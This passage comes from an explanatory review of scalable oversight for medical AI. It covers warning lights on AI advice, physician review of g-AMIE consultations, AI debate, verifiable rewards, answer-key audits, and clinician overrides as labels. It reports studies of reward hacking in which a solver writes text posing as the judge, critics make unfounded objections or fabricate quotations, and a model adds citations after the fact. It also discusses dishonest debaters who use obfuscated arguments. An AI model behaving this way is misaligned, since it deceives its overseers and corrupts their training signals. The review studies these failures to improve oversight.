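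Doctors who received this help scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The score combines sound and faulty recommendations. If all of the benefit came from the three faulty ones, it would be about 15 points on each. The doctors received the benchmark figure and the light together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

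#### When the checkers share the error

The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the three checking models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which was also the adviser. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 80%. If the models rate a wrong recommendation at 90%, 60% and 30%, the average is 60% and the light is red. If all three make the same mistake and rate the recommendation at 95%, the light is orange, as it would be for most sound advice. One low rating may not be enough to turn the light red. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 55% average about 82%, which also gives orange.

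A missing warning may do harm of its own if doctors find it reassuring. To take invented figures, suppose a doctor without any lights catches 30% of errors. With lights, the doctor catches 60% of the errors marked red and only 10% of the others. If the checkers mark a share s of the errors red, the doctor catches

0.6s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.5s

of all errors. When the checkers mark 90% of errors red, the doctor catches 55% of them. When they mark only 20% red, the doctor catches 20%, which is worse than having no lights. In this example, the checkers have to flag more than 40% of errors to do any good.

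The trial probably favoured the checkers because the researchers inserted the errors, rather than using mistakes GPT-5.1 had made itself. A model is more likely to rate its own unprompted errors as correct, and perhaps those of other models trained on similar text. For example, all three models may assign high confidence to the same outdated guidance.

Giving the checkers the current guideline would help with that kind of error. A future trial should also include the adviser's natural mistakes and report separately on those that all the checkers endorsed. The 7.6 points are evidence that warnings can help doctors, but without these results a laboratory can't tell how well the method would work on the errors it most needs to catch.

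### Reviewing an AI's consultation

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's g-AMIE in 60 scenarios with actors playing patients. g-AMIE questioned each patient by text but was not allowed to give individual medical advice. It then wrote a note with a diagnosis and treatment plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A doctor approved its work afterwards.

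A primary care physician experienced in supervising others later reviewed the case. The reviewer could read the full conversation and edit the note and message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, 20 early-career primary care physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants handled the same scenarios under the same restrictions. Reviewers did not know whether the AI or a person had written each note.

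Independent physicians rated the overall quality of the reviewed result favourably in 68.3% of scenarios for g-AMIE, 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 35.0% for the early-career physicians. The comparison probably understates the clinicians' ability, because they had no training in this unusual way of working. Even with g-AMIE, the raters approved the reviewer's final decision in only half of the scenarios.

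Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing g-AMIE's work than conducting a full consultation by text. The figure for full consultations came from an earlier study, so the saving is approximate. Reviewers found the work mentally demanding. They took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's notes than human-written ones, probably because g-AMIE's were longer.

#### What the reviewers changed

Review rarely improved g-AMIE's diagnoses. Edits improved diagnostic quality in four of 60 scenarios (6.7%), reduced it in 13 (21.7%) and made no difference in the other 43. Reviewers improved the diagnoses more often when people had written the notes, doing so in 12 scenarios for the early-career physicians and 10 for the other group.

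One reason is that g-AMIE left less to correct. In an automated check, its first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians. Some of the apparent damage may also come from how raters judged the notes. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's text or removed its reasons for a diagnosis, and Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the usual standards for medical notes may not suit edited AI drafts.

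Reviewers were much better at removing invented details, which they corrected consistently. These details appeared about as often in g-AMIE's notes as in those written by humans. The conversation was on the same screen as the note, so reviewers could check whether the patient had mentioned a symptom.

*For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes from speech, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, but it also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

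A laboratory could turn doctors' edits into preference labels, with the doctor's version preferred and the AI's draft rejected. With g-AMIE's notes, such labels would have taught a model to stop inventing symptoms. But about three-quarters of the edits that changed the quality of the diagnosis made it worse, so in those cases the labels would have marked the worse version as preferred. A laboratory could accept edits that the conversation supports and send any change of diagnosis to a second doctor, who would compare the two versions without knowing which was the AI's.

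## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

In most of those trials, doctors saw one AI's advice and had to find its errors alone. Debate gives a second AI a reason to find them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The judge may know far less than either system.

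### How a debate works

A debate has five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

After training, a developer needs only the answers from step 2, so users never have to read a debate. People could not judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict their verdicts, much like the reward model in RLHF. Debate differs from RLHF mainly in what the human evaluator reads before choosing.

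Suppose a doctor who has not read the trials of preventive antibiotics judges a debate on the parent's question. The debater defending answer B, that the evidence is insufficient, quotes Cochrane's 2011 review. The debater defending answer A, that the drugs may help a little, replies that Cochrane published a new edition in 2019 and quotes its conclusion that the drugs may lower the risk of another infection. B's defender objects that "may" leaves the matter open. A's defender answers that answer A is worded just as cautiously. The doctor now has to check which edition is newer and whether its conclusion matches answer A, which takes a minute or two and does not require appraising a trial.

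The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false answer consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. A debate can also stay short, because it follows a single line of argument and leaves out points neither side disputes. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where an amateur can't tell whether a professional's move is good but can see who wins when two strong players play on from it.

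According to "AI Safety via Debate", only experiments can show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a given setting. In the paper's small test, a judge program had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to name its false digit in advance, so each debater should state its answer before arguing.

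### What the theory proves

The theoretical result replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one AI supplies an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. In a two-turn debate on question q, the first debater wins if

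∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, some statement x convinces the judge H whatever reply y the opponent makes. Irving and colleagues prove that, with enough turns, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take an impossibly long time.

The method for debating a count of prime numbers works equally well with medical records. Suppose a debater states how many of a million records mention a resistant infection, and the opponent disputes the number. The first debater must then give a count for each half of the records. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, or they don't add up. The opponent picks a half to dispute, and the first debater divides it again. After 20 divisions, they disagree about a single record, which the judge can read.

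The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and cannot fake the evidence they reveal, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that the question has a definite answer. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy rather than a guarantee about people. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxes the assumption of perfect play by designing debates that the honest side can win with limited computation, even if the dishonest side has far more.

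Medical conclusions fit this model poorly. They often combine many trials, none of them decisive, so there may be no single record that settles the dispute. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak trial only if the other side had overstated what the trial shows. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge, so the approach needs testing.

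### Consultancy and the early experiments

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question the AI. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, because the judge hears only one side.

Consultancy is an easy method for debate to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it scores 50%. A good medical model would argue for wrong answers less often. Open consultancy, where the AI chooses which answer to argue for, is a fairer comparison.

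In the early experiments, judges answered questions about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote the story, and software verified the quotations. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that longer debates helped when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters in 2024, with human judges reaching up to 88% accuracy.

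The benefit of debate shrank when judges could read the text themselves. In another 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on tasks such as mathematics and coding, with nothing hidden from the judge, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence for the judge rather than from checking it better.

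Doctors who label answers quickly would still benefit from the evidence debaters find. But the debaters in the story experiments had the whole text. Medical debaters have to search the literature, and if neither finds the 2019 review, accurate quotations from the 2011 edition will make an outdated answer look well supported.

### COVID-19 claims and prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to medicine. The participants were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims were true or false, for example that cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. The correct answers came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to relevant sources.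 Participants recorded an answer before and after each three-round session.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. About half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. For sceptics, debate's advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

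The consultancy figures also allow a comparison with a more realistic consultant. When the consultant argued for the right answer, participants ended up right 84% of the time. When it argued for the wrong one, they were right only 37% of the time. If a consultant were right in a share m of cases and people responded to it in the same way, consultancy would match the 70% accuracy of debate when

0.84m + 0.37(1 − m) = 0.70, so m ≈ 0.70

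Consultancy would therefore have given more correct judgements than debate if the consultant had been right more than about 70% of the time. Accepting everything the consultant said would have given even more. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any method of oversight with this baseline.

For training, however, the gap between how often right and wrong answers win also matters. Consultants persuaded participants 84% of the time when they were right and 63% of the time when they were wrong, a difference of 21 points. In debates, the right side won 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, a difference of 40 points. Debate would therefore have rewarded right answers over wrong ones almost twice as strongly as consultancy, even though a good consultant would have led to more correct judgements.

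Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges. GPT-4o scored 69.8% after debates, about the same as people, and 78.5% when it was told to imitate particular participants and the debaters knew whom it was imitating. The AI judges may have already known some of the answers, because the claims come from published research.

### Larger groups and less familiar questions

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well, such as bioprinted organs and supercomputers. For each, they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of at most 100 words. Each person judged only one pair, before and after the debate.

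| Human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate with weighted group votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate group's score rose by 16 points, a statistically significant increase, but it started well below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups this small, the debate group's final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and its nine-point lead over the consultancy group could be due to chance.

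Weighted voting, which gave more influence to people who were more confident after the debate, reached the highest accuracy. An ordinary majority vote reached 62.5%. Both results come from regrouping judgements that Carro and colleagues had already collected. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Judges who reported at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the judges. A laboratory could use the verdicts of confident judges and send the remaining questions to a specialist, though it would need many more specialists if most debates left judges unsure.

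Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the AI judges already knew many of the answers, so their accuracy had further to fall than the human judges' did. A laboratory that wants to use AI judges in place of people should therefore test the model it plans to use.

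### Debate as a source of rewards

So far, the debates have only helped a judge reach a verdict. In the original proposal, the debaters also train on the verdicts, which can reward them for honesty or for exploiting the judge.

Elasky and colleagues studied the verdicts without training on them. One AI proposed a solution to a coding problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker AI judge, which could see the problem and the solution, decided whether the solution was correct. Debate improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy for three of the five model pairs and had no clear effect for the other two. For the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate.

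Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, but a laboratory could test both conditions with little effort before using debate. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so at least before training, this kind of debate works much like giving the judge one good critique. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge also needs a minimum level of ability.

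Training debaters can make a judge more or less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were more accurate when debaters had trained against copies of themselves, after an earlier attempt had shown no significant gain. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a critic attacked its solutions. The solutions improved, but the critic learned to win with harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers.

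#### Less reward hacking in mathematics

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with stronger models and harder problems. The study measured reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards by exploiting the judge's errors. A Gemini model played both the solver and the critic, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six were favourable, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither the judge nor the training process used the answer key.

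Without a critic, by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's solutions included text written as if by the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the solver did not develop such tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the answer key.

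The sustained accuracy is more important than the two-point gain. A developer can see when accuracy peaks in mathematics and stop training there, but in medicine no answer key would show that the model had started to get worse. A method that doesn't collapse is therefore more useful in medicine than one with a slightly higher peak.

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, without a critic, much as RLHF does. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

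The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but it could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic rarely conceded by the end of training, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. A medical critic with the same incentive might invent side effects for a sound treatment.

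When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to fabricate quotations. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. So rebuttals can help during training, even though Elasky and colleagues found no benefit in untrained debates. Fabricated quotations should be easier to stop than bad reasoning, since software can check a quotation against its source.

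### When the debaters far outmatch the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena and modelled a chain of supervision in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the weaker side is expected to win one contest in eleven, they estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time. The estimates for three other oversight games were between 9.4% and 13.5%. Success rates generally fell as the gap widened.

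Debate's much higher figure does not show that it works better than the other games, because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, whereas a random player in the other games almost never wins. By this estimate, debate gave almost no protection at a gap of 400 points. On one set of questions in the same experiments, however, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters became no better at misleading them. Improving the judge, for instance by giving a doctor more time and the current guideline, could therefore help even when the debaters are strong.

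In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues argue that competition is the problem with debate, since it rewards debaters for persuading the judge. They propose that two AI systems with different answers work together to find the exact point on which they disagree. Each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then checks the answer they agree on or, if they can't agree, decides the remaining point. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate.

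The method assumes that both systems argue in good faith. A dishonest system could hold out until the honest one gave way. Honest systems can also agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The danger is greater when both have learned from the same older guidelines. In a debate on the parent's question, A's defender has a reason to keep looking for a newer review, but two cooperating systems might settle on B and stop.

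### Objections and replies

#### Arguments that are too long to check

A dishonest debater may present an argument with so many steps that the opponent can't find the mistake, even though it knows the conclusion is false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In medicine, one bad assumption could easily go unnoticed in a statistical analysis that combines dozens of trials.

Checking steps at random is not much help. If one of an argument's 50 steps is wrong, a judge who checks ten has a 20% chance of finding it. Checking every step makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but each further check also gives the judge another chance to reject a true one by mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes this problem in its analysis of how people can verify a model's claims. If a judge assesses each step of a sound argument correctly 98%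 of the time, the argument passes all 50 checks only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with this problem. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The estimator can lower its confidence in an argument without having to say which step is wrong. In early experiments reported in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game on long reasoning tasks and found misaligned incentives, even though they had designed the rewards to match the theory.

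#### Errors that judges share

If a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the opponent may not be able to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues recognised this risk in 2018 and suggested using several judges, training them, or giving more weight to those who judge well. Voudouris and colleagues have since argued that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied jury might prevent this.

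Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs about a topic and tested them in juries. When every judge was a copy of the same model, increasing the jury from three to seven did not improve accuracy, and discussion sometimes reduced it. In juries of three copies, a lone judge with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. When the three judges had different models and personalities, lone judges gave up the right answer 18.7% of the time and adopted it 25.8% of the time. That difference could be due to chance, but the pattern was clearer in juries of seven.

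A medical jury could combine specialists with general practitioners and include people trained in different countries. It should vote before discussion, so that confident members can't sway the rest. Even a varied jury can't correct a mistaken belief that every member shares, like the one many doctors once held about compression stockings after a stroke.

#### Evidence that is unsettled or has just changed

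Most experiments assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, so the judge always has a right answer to pick, but doctors often don't have one. Under the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, both debaters may give the same answer, and either may say that no one knows. Judges should reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. On the parent's question in 2015, B's defender could have challenged the opponent to name a trial that settled the matter, and a failure to name one would have supported B.

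If judges applying this rule demand too little justification for admitting ignorance, debaters will learn that it is the safest way to win, and the model will tell parents that the evidence is insufficient even when it is good. Developers would notice if the model did this constantly, but not if it did so only on questions where neither debater knew of a recent trial.

None of these experiments tested recent changes in medical knowledge. Rahman and colleagues removed claims whose truth depended heavily on the date, and the training experiments used mathematics, where correct answers don't change. Since language models recall older guidance better than newer guidance, both debaters may rely on the same outdated recommendation. The debaters would need a search tool and a rule requiring each to look for newer editions of any guideline the other cites.

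A judge's verdict can become outdated, as a preference label can. But a debate's transcript records the evidence each side relied on, so a laboratory could find the debates that relied on outdated evidence and run them again.

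## Training on answers that can be checked

A debate still ends with a judge's opinion, so training on the verdicts rewards whatever persuades the judge. When a question has an answer key, a program can score the model's answer against the key without a judge. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), such verifiable rewards have worked best in mathematics and programming. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiments, training with the answer key beat training on a weaker model's verdicts.

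### How a verifiable reward works

In its simplest form, the reward is

r(x, y) = 1 if answer y matches the key for question x, and 0 otherwise

Most of the medical systems described below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, which compares several answers to the same question. Suppose a model calculates a child's dose eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so the two right answers are 0.75 above average and the six wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are the same and the model has nothing to learn from, so questions must be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

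An answer key avoids several problems with preference labels. Responses get no credit for a warm tone. As with a rubric, one entry can be used to score any number of responses, and correcting that entry removes an outdated answer completely.

However, the reward depends only on the parts of a reply that the answer key covers. A reply that gives the right dose and then tells the parent to ignore a fever would receive the full reward.

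### Which medical questions have a key

| Task | What a program can check | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | The chosen option | The reasoning |
| Risk scores | A number from a published formula | Whether the score suits the patient |
| Diagnoses confirmed later | The name of the disease | The questions and tests that led to it |
| Treatment advice | Agreement with a guideline or review | Whether the advice suits this patient |
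| Conversations with patients | A few stated facts | Clarity, tone and omissions |

Exam questions are the easiest to use because they come with answer keys, but they test a narrow skill. *G3PO* (2026) describes factual recall as a large part of medical tests of this kind. Its method, which adds preferences to the verifiable reward, had the highest score on three of four medical tests, including one tie, though training on the answer key alone also did well on all four.

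The parent asking about preventive antibiotics wants treatment advice. A laboratory could use the latest Cochrane review as the answer key and reward any reply that says the drugs may help a little. But the review reports an average across the children in the trials, and no answer key can be used to check whether a small benefit to this child justifies the risk of antibiotic resistance.

The order of a model's steps also matters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* points out that the right choice of drug may depend on whether the model first checked the patient's kidney function, allergies and other medicines. A model that guesses the right drug without checking earns the same reward as one that checks.

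Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DOCTOR-R1*, tried to reward both the diagnosis and the conversation. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to question simulated patients whose diagnoses were known in advance. A correct final diagnosis scored 1 point, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. An AI grader also scored every turn on eight qualities, including safety, empathy and the usefulness of the questions, with a fixed penalty for unsafe advice.

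The model scored 36.3 on HealthBench, compared with 26.4 for UltraMedical-70B, a medical model almost nine times its size. This comparison is between different models, so it can't show how much of the lead came from the known diagnoses and how much from the AI grades.

### Right answers with unsupported reasons

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *MedAgent-R1*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search guidelines, drug and disease databases, and research abstracts, then write a list of claims with citations and a final answer. They first trained it to imitate about 38,000 examples from stronger models, filtered for correct answers and well-supported claims, and then used reinforcement learning on 12,000 questions from medical question sets. One version was rewarded mainly for correct answers, and another also had to pass a check on its citations.

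The table shows average accuracy on four medical tests, the share of claims that had no citation or cited a source that did not support them, and two scores from 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| Training | Test accuracy | Unsupported claims | HealthBench accuracy | HealthBench safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 56.3 | 50.5 |
| Reward for answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 65.8 | 51.3 |
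| Reward for answers and citations | 75.1% | 4.7% | 66.5 | 64.5 |

The gains from training on the answer key therefore carried over only partly to open-ended conversations. Accuracy there rose by 9.5 points, but safety barely changed and the communication score fell slightly, from 57.2 to 55.1. The share of unsupported claims nearly doubled.

The model had learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. When Chen and colleagues replaced the documents it retrieved with irrelevant text, its accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 for the version also trained on citations. In a fast-changing field, a model that ignores what it retrieves is dangerous because it can give outdated advice while citing the current guideline.

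The remedy was to give credit for a right answer only if every claim passed the citation check. Leaving aside two small terms for search quality and the number of searches, a right answer whose claims have an average support score of 0.9 earns

1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45

If even one claim fails, the answer loses the 1 point and receives a penalty of 0.25. A wrong answer with the same well-supported claims earns 0.45, so the model scores higher for a wrong answer with sound citations than for a right answer with one bad citation. This strictness seems to matter. When the researchers kept the bonus for good citations but gave credit for right answers regardless of their citations, 12.8% of claims were unsupported.

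The citation check does not test whether a source is current. It uses a small language model to compare each claim with the cited passage, so a claim that accurately reports Cochrane's 2011 review would pass. Another limitation is that the HealthBench scores come from a single AI grader, GPT-5.5, though physicians who checked its judgements of the citations mostly agreed with them.

Researchers can also use known answers to train the checker. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to search medical sources and decide whether a chain of reasoning contains an error. Each training label indicates only whether the whole chain is right, so doctors don't have to mark every step.

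### When the answer key is wrong

MedCalc-Bench is a widely used test of whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. It has about 11,100 questions covering 55 scores and similar calculations. AI helped produce the answer key. GPT-3.5 matched notes to questions, GPT-4 extracted facts such as laboratory results, and scripts calculated the answers.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited the benchmark's answer key. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a physiologically impossible value. In another, a script counted part of a coma score twice. Some questions had no valid answer, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

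#### Finding the errors

The audit of the 1,047 test questions had three stages, each more expensive than the last.

1. Five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, reviewed each label and how the original pipeline had produced it. At least four of the five found a clinically meaningful error in 279 labels (26.6%). A physician checked seven of these and agreed each time.
2. Another five runs calculated each answer again from the notes alone, without seeing the old label. They could search for the formula, run code or reply that the question had no answer. Where at least four agreed, or three with a fourth very close, their answer became the new label. This produced 887 new labels, of which 220 differed from the old ones by more than 5% and another 66 said that the question could not be answered.
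3. Three physicians recalculated 50 of the answers on which the old and new labels differed most. One physician handled each case, usually without seeing either label.

The physicians' answers matched the old labels in 20% of the 50 cases and the new ones in 74%.

Ye and colleagues conclude from the second stage that at least 27% of the original labels (286 of 1,047) were probably wrong or impossible to compute. "At least" may be too strong, because the physician agreed with the old label in one in five disputed cases. If that rate held for all 286, about 22% of the test labels would be wrong. But this estimate leaves out the 160 questions on which the AI runs could not agree, which are probably harder and may contain more errors.

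#### The effect on training

The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 questions, one with the old labels and one with new labels made in the same way. Both started at 28% accuracy on the 50 cases that physicians had answered. Training raised accuracy to 38.4% with the old labels and 51.9% with the new ones.

That figure comes from the most disputed cases, where the choice of labels matters most. On all 887 relabelled test questions, the difference was 8.7 points, but the new labels also served as the answer key. On related medical tests, the difference was about one point. So the audit clearly improved the model's calculations but did little for its general medical ability.

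The model learned something useful even from the faulty key. Errors in the scripts were probably the most harmful, because a faulty script makes the same mistake on every question that uses it, and a model can learn that mistake as if it were the formula.

#### What the doctors' time bought

The physicians saw only the 50 test questions where their review was most likely to change a label, fewer than 5% of the test set. If each calculation took ten minutes at $150 an hour, those 50 cases would cost $1,250, compared with about $26,000 for the full test set and $250,000 for the full training set.

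But nobody checked the 601 questions on which the old and new labels agreed. The five runs used the same model, so a vote among them can't remove a misreading they share, and GPT-4 may have made the same mistake earlier. An outdated scoring rule that many websites still carry could easily cause such a mistake. A laboratory could look for these errors by having doctors also check a random sample of the undisputed labels. If they checked 50 and found no errors, the error rate among the rest would probably be below 6%, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045).

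### Patient outcomes as a key

For treatment advice, the most natural answer key is what happened to the patient. Whether a child had another infection does not depend on a doctor's opinion, and a new outcome can contradict an old guideline.

Outcomes take time to observe, however. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, suggest blood pressure after 30 days or hospital admission within 90 days as signals for chronic disease. A child on preventive antibiotics may need a year of follow-up, and resistant bacteria may appear even later. By then the AI lab may have replaced the model that gave the advice.

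Outcomes also depend on which patients receive a treatment. Suppose that doctors give preventive antibiotics mostly to children with an abnormal urinary tract, who are at higher risk. In this invented example, the drugs reduce repeat infections from 40% to 30% in high-risk children and from 10% to 8% in the rest. If 80% of treated children are high-risk, but only 20% of untreated children are, the infection rates are

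- treated: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 8% = 25.6%
- untreated: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

Because of confounding, a model trained on the raw outcomes would learn that the drugs do harm, even though they help both groups. Statistical methods can correct for this if the records show which children were high-risk, but not if the doctor noticed something and never wrote it down. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would need such methods but don't develop them.

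Randomising the treatment would remove the confounding, but outcomes would still vary by chance. A trial would need about 3,200 children in each group to reliably detect a fall from 10% to 8%. Training on outcomes therefore suits large effects that appear quickly, and Cochrane has already collected much of the evidence that outcomes can provide about small ones.

### Overrides as labels

Doctors also respond to AI advice immediately, by accepting, changing or rejecting it. Reviews found that doctors overrode 46% to 96% of software alerts about medicines. Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude propose treating each override as a preference label that ranks the doctor's action above the AI's recommendation. They estimate that 50 clinicians managing chronic diseases could produce at least 500,000 responses to recommendations in six months, without being paid separately for labelling.

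An override may reveal more about the clinician than about the advice. One example is a recommendation to start a heart failure drug that guidelines support. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and accepts. A nurse practitioner agrees with the guideline but has never started the drug alone, and so refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts because she accepts almost everything. Only the first response is good evidence about the recommendation.

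Other overrides reflect facts missing from the record, a clinic's rules or a lack of time. Where clinics earn money from each visit, a referral may also pay better than a prescription.

Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject the drug because they lack experience with it, and the 15 experienced ones accept it. Ordinary RLHF would learn that the recommendation is bad. Singh and colleagues would instead give each response a weight of

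β₀ + β₁κ

where κ is the clinician's estimated skill in that area, from 0 to 1. If inexperienced clinicians have a weight of 0.6 and experienced ones a weight of 2, the rejections count for 21 and the acceptances for 30, so the recommendation wins with 59% of the weighted vote.

κ is hard to estimate. The proposal measures it by how well the current reward model predicts a clinician's choices, so clinicians who agree with the model gain influence over it. If experienced doctors share an outdated habit, the weighting strengthens it. The proposal would use patient outcomes to catch such errors, which brings back the problems of delay and confounding. The system may also stop showing advice that doctors often reject, and if they were wrong to reject it, no later response can correct the mistake.

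Singh and colleagues report no results, but the trials of doctors checking AI give some idea of the risk. In Bentegeac and colleagues' kidney trial, participants often kept a wrong answer after seeing GPT-5's correct suggestion. Those choices would have trained the model against its own correct answers if they had been used as labels. Recording the reason for each override would help separate these cases from useful corrections, as it would for ordinary preference labels.

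### Learning from a weaker teacher

Most medical questions will have no reliable answer key, whatever an AI laboratory does. For those questions, the laboratory has to hope that a model trained on imperfect labels will do better than the people who supplied them.

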